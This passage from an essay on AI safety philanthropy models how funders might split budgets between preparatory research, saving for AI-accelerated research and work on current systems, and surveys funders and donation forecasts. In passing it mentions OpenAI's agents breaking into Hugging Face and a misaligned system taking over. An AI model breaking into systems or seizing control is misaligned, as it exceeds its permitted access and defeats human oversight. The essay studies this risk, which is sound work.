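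| Change to the inputs | Preparatory | Saving | Current-system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 26% | 32% |
| Carry-over rises from 0.25 to 0.6 | 21% | 13% | 65% |
| Fit falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 4% | 43% | 53% |
| Feasible share rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 24% | 58% | 18% |
| Research multiplier rises from 1.5 to 10 | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Multiplier rises to 10 and arrival risk to 0.9 | 43% | 24% | 33% |

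With the original inputs, the exact split hardly matters. A funder who gave each route a third would lose only 0.5% of the total value, because the three routes are worth nearly the same. When the multiplier is 10, an equal split would lose 24%, because saving is then worth 2.1, more than five times as much as preparatory work.

A multiplier of 10 means that a saved dollar buys ten times as much research, thanks to AI researchers or investment gains. If the arrival risk also rises to 0.9, the funder will probably never get to use that dollar, and saving is worth only 0.3. This combination is quite plausible, because the AI progress that makes research cheaper also brings the decisive system closer.

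Suppose a funder thinks the multiplier is equally likely to be 1.5 or 10. If the arrival risk is 0.3 either way, the funder should save 84% of the budget, but if a multiplier of 10 always comes with an arrival risk of 0.9, the funder should save only 25%. The funder therefore needs to know whether cheap research will come well before the decisive system, and can't learn that from a forecast of research prices alone.

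The best split also depends on how sharply returns diminish. If they diminish as sharply as Cook and Corlouer assumed for research, the original split barely changes, but with a multiplier of 10, the share worth saving falls from 94% to 85%.

#### When one kind of work helps another

The most serious omission is any interaction between the three routes. Saved money may achieve little without people who can direct AI researchers, and preparatory work is one way to train such people. In the case with a multiplier of 10 and an arrival risk of 0.3, suppose that saved money achieves only half its value if the funder has paid for no preparatory work. The other half grows with the square root of the share of the budget spent on preparation, and reaches its full amount when that share is 25%. The best split is then 25% for preparatory work, 73% for saving and 2% for current-system work. Keeping the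 earlier split, with 3% for preparation, would lose a quarter of the total value.

Work on current systems could have similar effects. It gives researchers real failures to study, and safer models can do more of the later research. So the table's tiny shares for everything except saving are probably too low, even for somebody who believes the multiplier will be 10.

The calculation also treats the decision as final and ignores other funders. In practice, a funder can choose again next year, which makes a wrong split less risky, but only for the money it has not spent.

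### Expecting a tenfold return

Some people expect a multiplier of 10 or more. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss whether philanthropists should save most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times. AI that can replace human workers would also remove the staff shortages that make it hard for organisations to grow quickly. They describe this as early research. MacAskill worries that learning to give well may take real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors.

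*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks the figure should be 30–50%. If the giving were spread evenly from August 2026, when the post appeared, the donor would give about 1.5% of that budget a year under MacAskill's suggestion and 9–15% under Carol N's.

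The main objection to waiting is that other donors hold AI shares too. Suppose a donor could supply half of all funding this year by giving $1 billion. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, Carol N expects future donors' money to have grown tenfold as well, to $1 trillion a year. The donor's $10 billion would then be 1% of the total. If a gift's impact is proportional to its share of all funding, waiting would reduce the impact to a fiftieth of what it would have been this year.

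For alignment, that comparison overstates the advantage of giving now, because most of the trillion would go to other causes. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the donor's $10 billion would be 20% of that funding, compared with 50% now. Giving now would still be better, but by a factor of 2.5 rather than 50.

The disagreement is also about what the money is for. In the comments, Carol N suggests that MacAskill cares more about making a surviving civilisation as good as possible than about preventing extinction. Money may have more influence over how good that civilisation is once the change is under way. But alignment research has to be ready before a misaligned system takes over, so a funder who accepts MacAskill's view of the long-run future could still spend its alignment budget early.

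Savings in AI shares can also collapse. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked roughly five informed people how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, since money would be worth less in that world. That may be true of emergency spending, but if AI slowed down, long research projects would be more likely to finish in time, and their funders would have just lost the money to pay for them.

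### Spending that keeps choices open

MacAskill and Carol N agree on more than their percentages suggest. MacAskill separates ordinary donations from spending that will let a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time, and he thinks the second kind will often look best. Carol N replies that ordinary donations do much the same, because they start organisations that need years to grow, and because funders learn what works by making them.

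Cook and Corlouer's second model divides a community's activities into building up things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and doing work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. With a median AGI date of 2030, the community should use 5–10% of its capacity each year on the second kind, and with a median of 2040 or 2050, at most about 3%. In a version of Dickens's 2021 model where capacity-building returns 20% a year and the field has 1% of the workers it needs, everybody should build capacity until 2050. Neither result suits a funder who expects AGI within a year or two, because the new capacity would have no time to grow.

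#### Trained people

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the funder's first grant, $250,000 in 2019, to the programme that became MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. The programme was then a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

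The grant bought options in the strict sense, because later funders could hire these people for projects that nobody had thought of in 2019. It is one of Coefficient Giving's best examples, so a typical training grant will do worse. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and some of those it accepts would have entered the field anyway.

#### Measuring tools

Testing how useful AI systems are as researchers would help a funder decide how to divide its budget over time. For the funder who thinks the multiplier is equally likely to be 1.5 or 10, with an arrival risk of 0.3, learning the true multiplier before dividing the budget would raise the expected value by 5.5%. Because returns diminish, that gain would justify spending up to 10% of the budget on the information. Testing whether AI agents can do current grantees' work, as Cotra suggested, would cost far less, but the test has to measure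 the kind of research the funder wants to buy.

#### Well-posed problems

Precise conjectures and reliable benchmarks give later AI researchers clear goals, which raises the feasible share in the illustrative split. If the multiplier is 10 and the feasible share rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the value of the whole budget nearly doubles.

#### Access to AI labour and computing power

A funder could also pay an AI company today for the right to buy AI research later at a fixed price. Suppose an hour of this research will be worth 3 to the funder and will cost either 1 or 5, with equal chances. Without an agreement, the funder buys only at the low price and gains 2 half the time, or 1 on average. With the right to buy at 1, it always gains 2, which is 1 more on average, so it should pay up to 1 for the right. If the company would honour the agreement only half the time when the price is high, the right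 is worth 0.5. The agreement therefore needs a penalty for refusal large enough to deter a company whose computing power has just become extremely valuable.

Some options disappear if nobody funds them now. A 2026 forum post, *we need unhobbled donors*, argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, because elections pass and talented young people choose other careers. Elections matter more for policy than for research, but career choices affect alignment directly, since someone who enters another field in 2026 won't have two years of alignment experience in 2028.

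### How developers and funders divide their effort

In 2023, Anthropic published a plan based on how hard AI safety might turn out to be. In the easy case, existing methods, such as training from human preferences, would mostly be enough. In the middle case, catastrophe was a real danger, but a lot of scientific and engineering work could prevent it. In the hard case, nobody could make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to produce evidence of this and help stop its development. The company said it would pursue a portfolio of research to cover all three cases, but gave no percentages.

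Anthropic's plan divides work by difficulty instead of date, and the two don't match exactly. Work on current systems is most valuable in the easy case, and preparatory work in the intermediate case. Neither solves the problem in the hard case, so some money should go to tests that could show the hard case is real. The illustrative split includes no money for such tests. Because the plan gives no percentages, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has followed it or moved resources as evidence came in.

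Funders publish funding amounts, but they rarely separate work on current systems from preparation for future ones, or say how much they are holding in reserve. The digest *ai safety funder bulletin* lists the largest funders, but many of its figures are estimates, it may count some money twice, and its totals include policy and other work besides alignment research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
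|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Together, these five expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. They are not waiting for AI to make research cheap, though nobody can calculate their spending rates without knowing how much they have saved.

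Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, worth $157 million in total, up from $46 million the year before. According to its letter, more capable models had made safety experiments more productive, so the field now lacked money and people more than promising ideas. Coefficient Giving describes its approach to AI as diversified and has a separate effort to prepare for very early arrival. Its $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 was slightly larger than all the technical grants of 2025 combined, although Resolution will spend it over several years. One decision can therefore move a large part of the field's money towards preparatory work.

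Independent checks on current systems also get substantial support. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan also links the next wave of funding to two AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

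Donations from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders may arrive faster than the field can use them. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models a main scenario in which these donations raise yearly funding for AI safety, narrowly defined, from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. The field can spend only $0.92 billion of that effectively in 2028, and it takes until 2033 to catch up. By then, about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario rather than a forecast. It depends on two companies' share prices, and it leaves out Coefficient Giving, so the jump for the whole field would be smaller.

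If something like this happens, the field will have a great deal of saved money in 2028 whatever any one funder does now. Another dollar saved in 2026 would add to the money waiting to be spent, while a dollar that helps start an organisation could allow some of that money to be used. A commenter on Dickens's 2026 post says that the expected growth in other people's donations significantly influences the commenter's own.

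Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* seeks founders to create ambitious new AI safety organisations. These compete with existing grantees for grant assessors' time. In Coefficient Giving's experience, a new organisation takes far more work per dollar at first but can achieve more later. In March 2026, its chief executive wrote that AI grants might not rise dramatically that year, because Coefficient Giving would prioritise longer-term growth over immediate growth if it had to choose. The funder digest expected $1 billion for 2026, which suggests that Coefficient Giving may not have had to choose between them.
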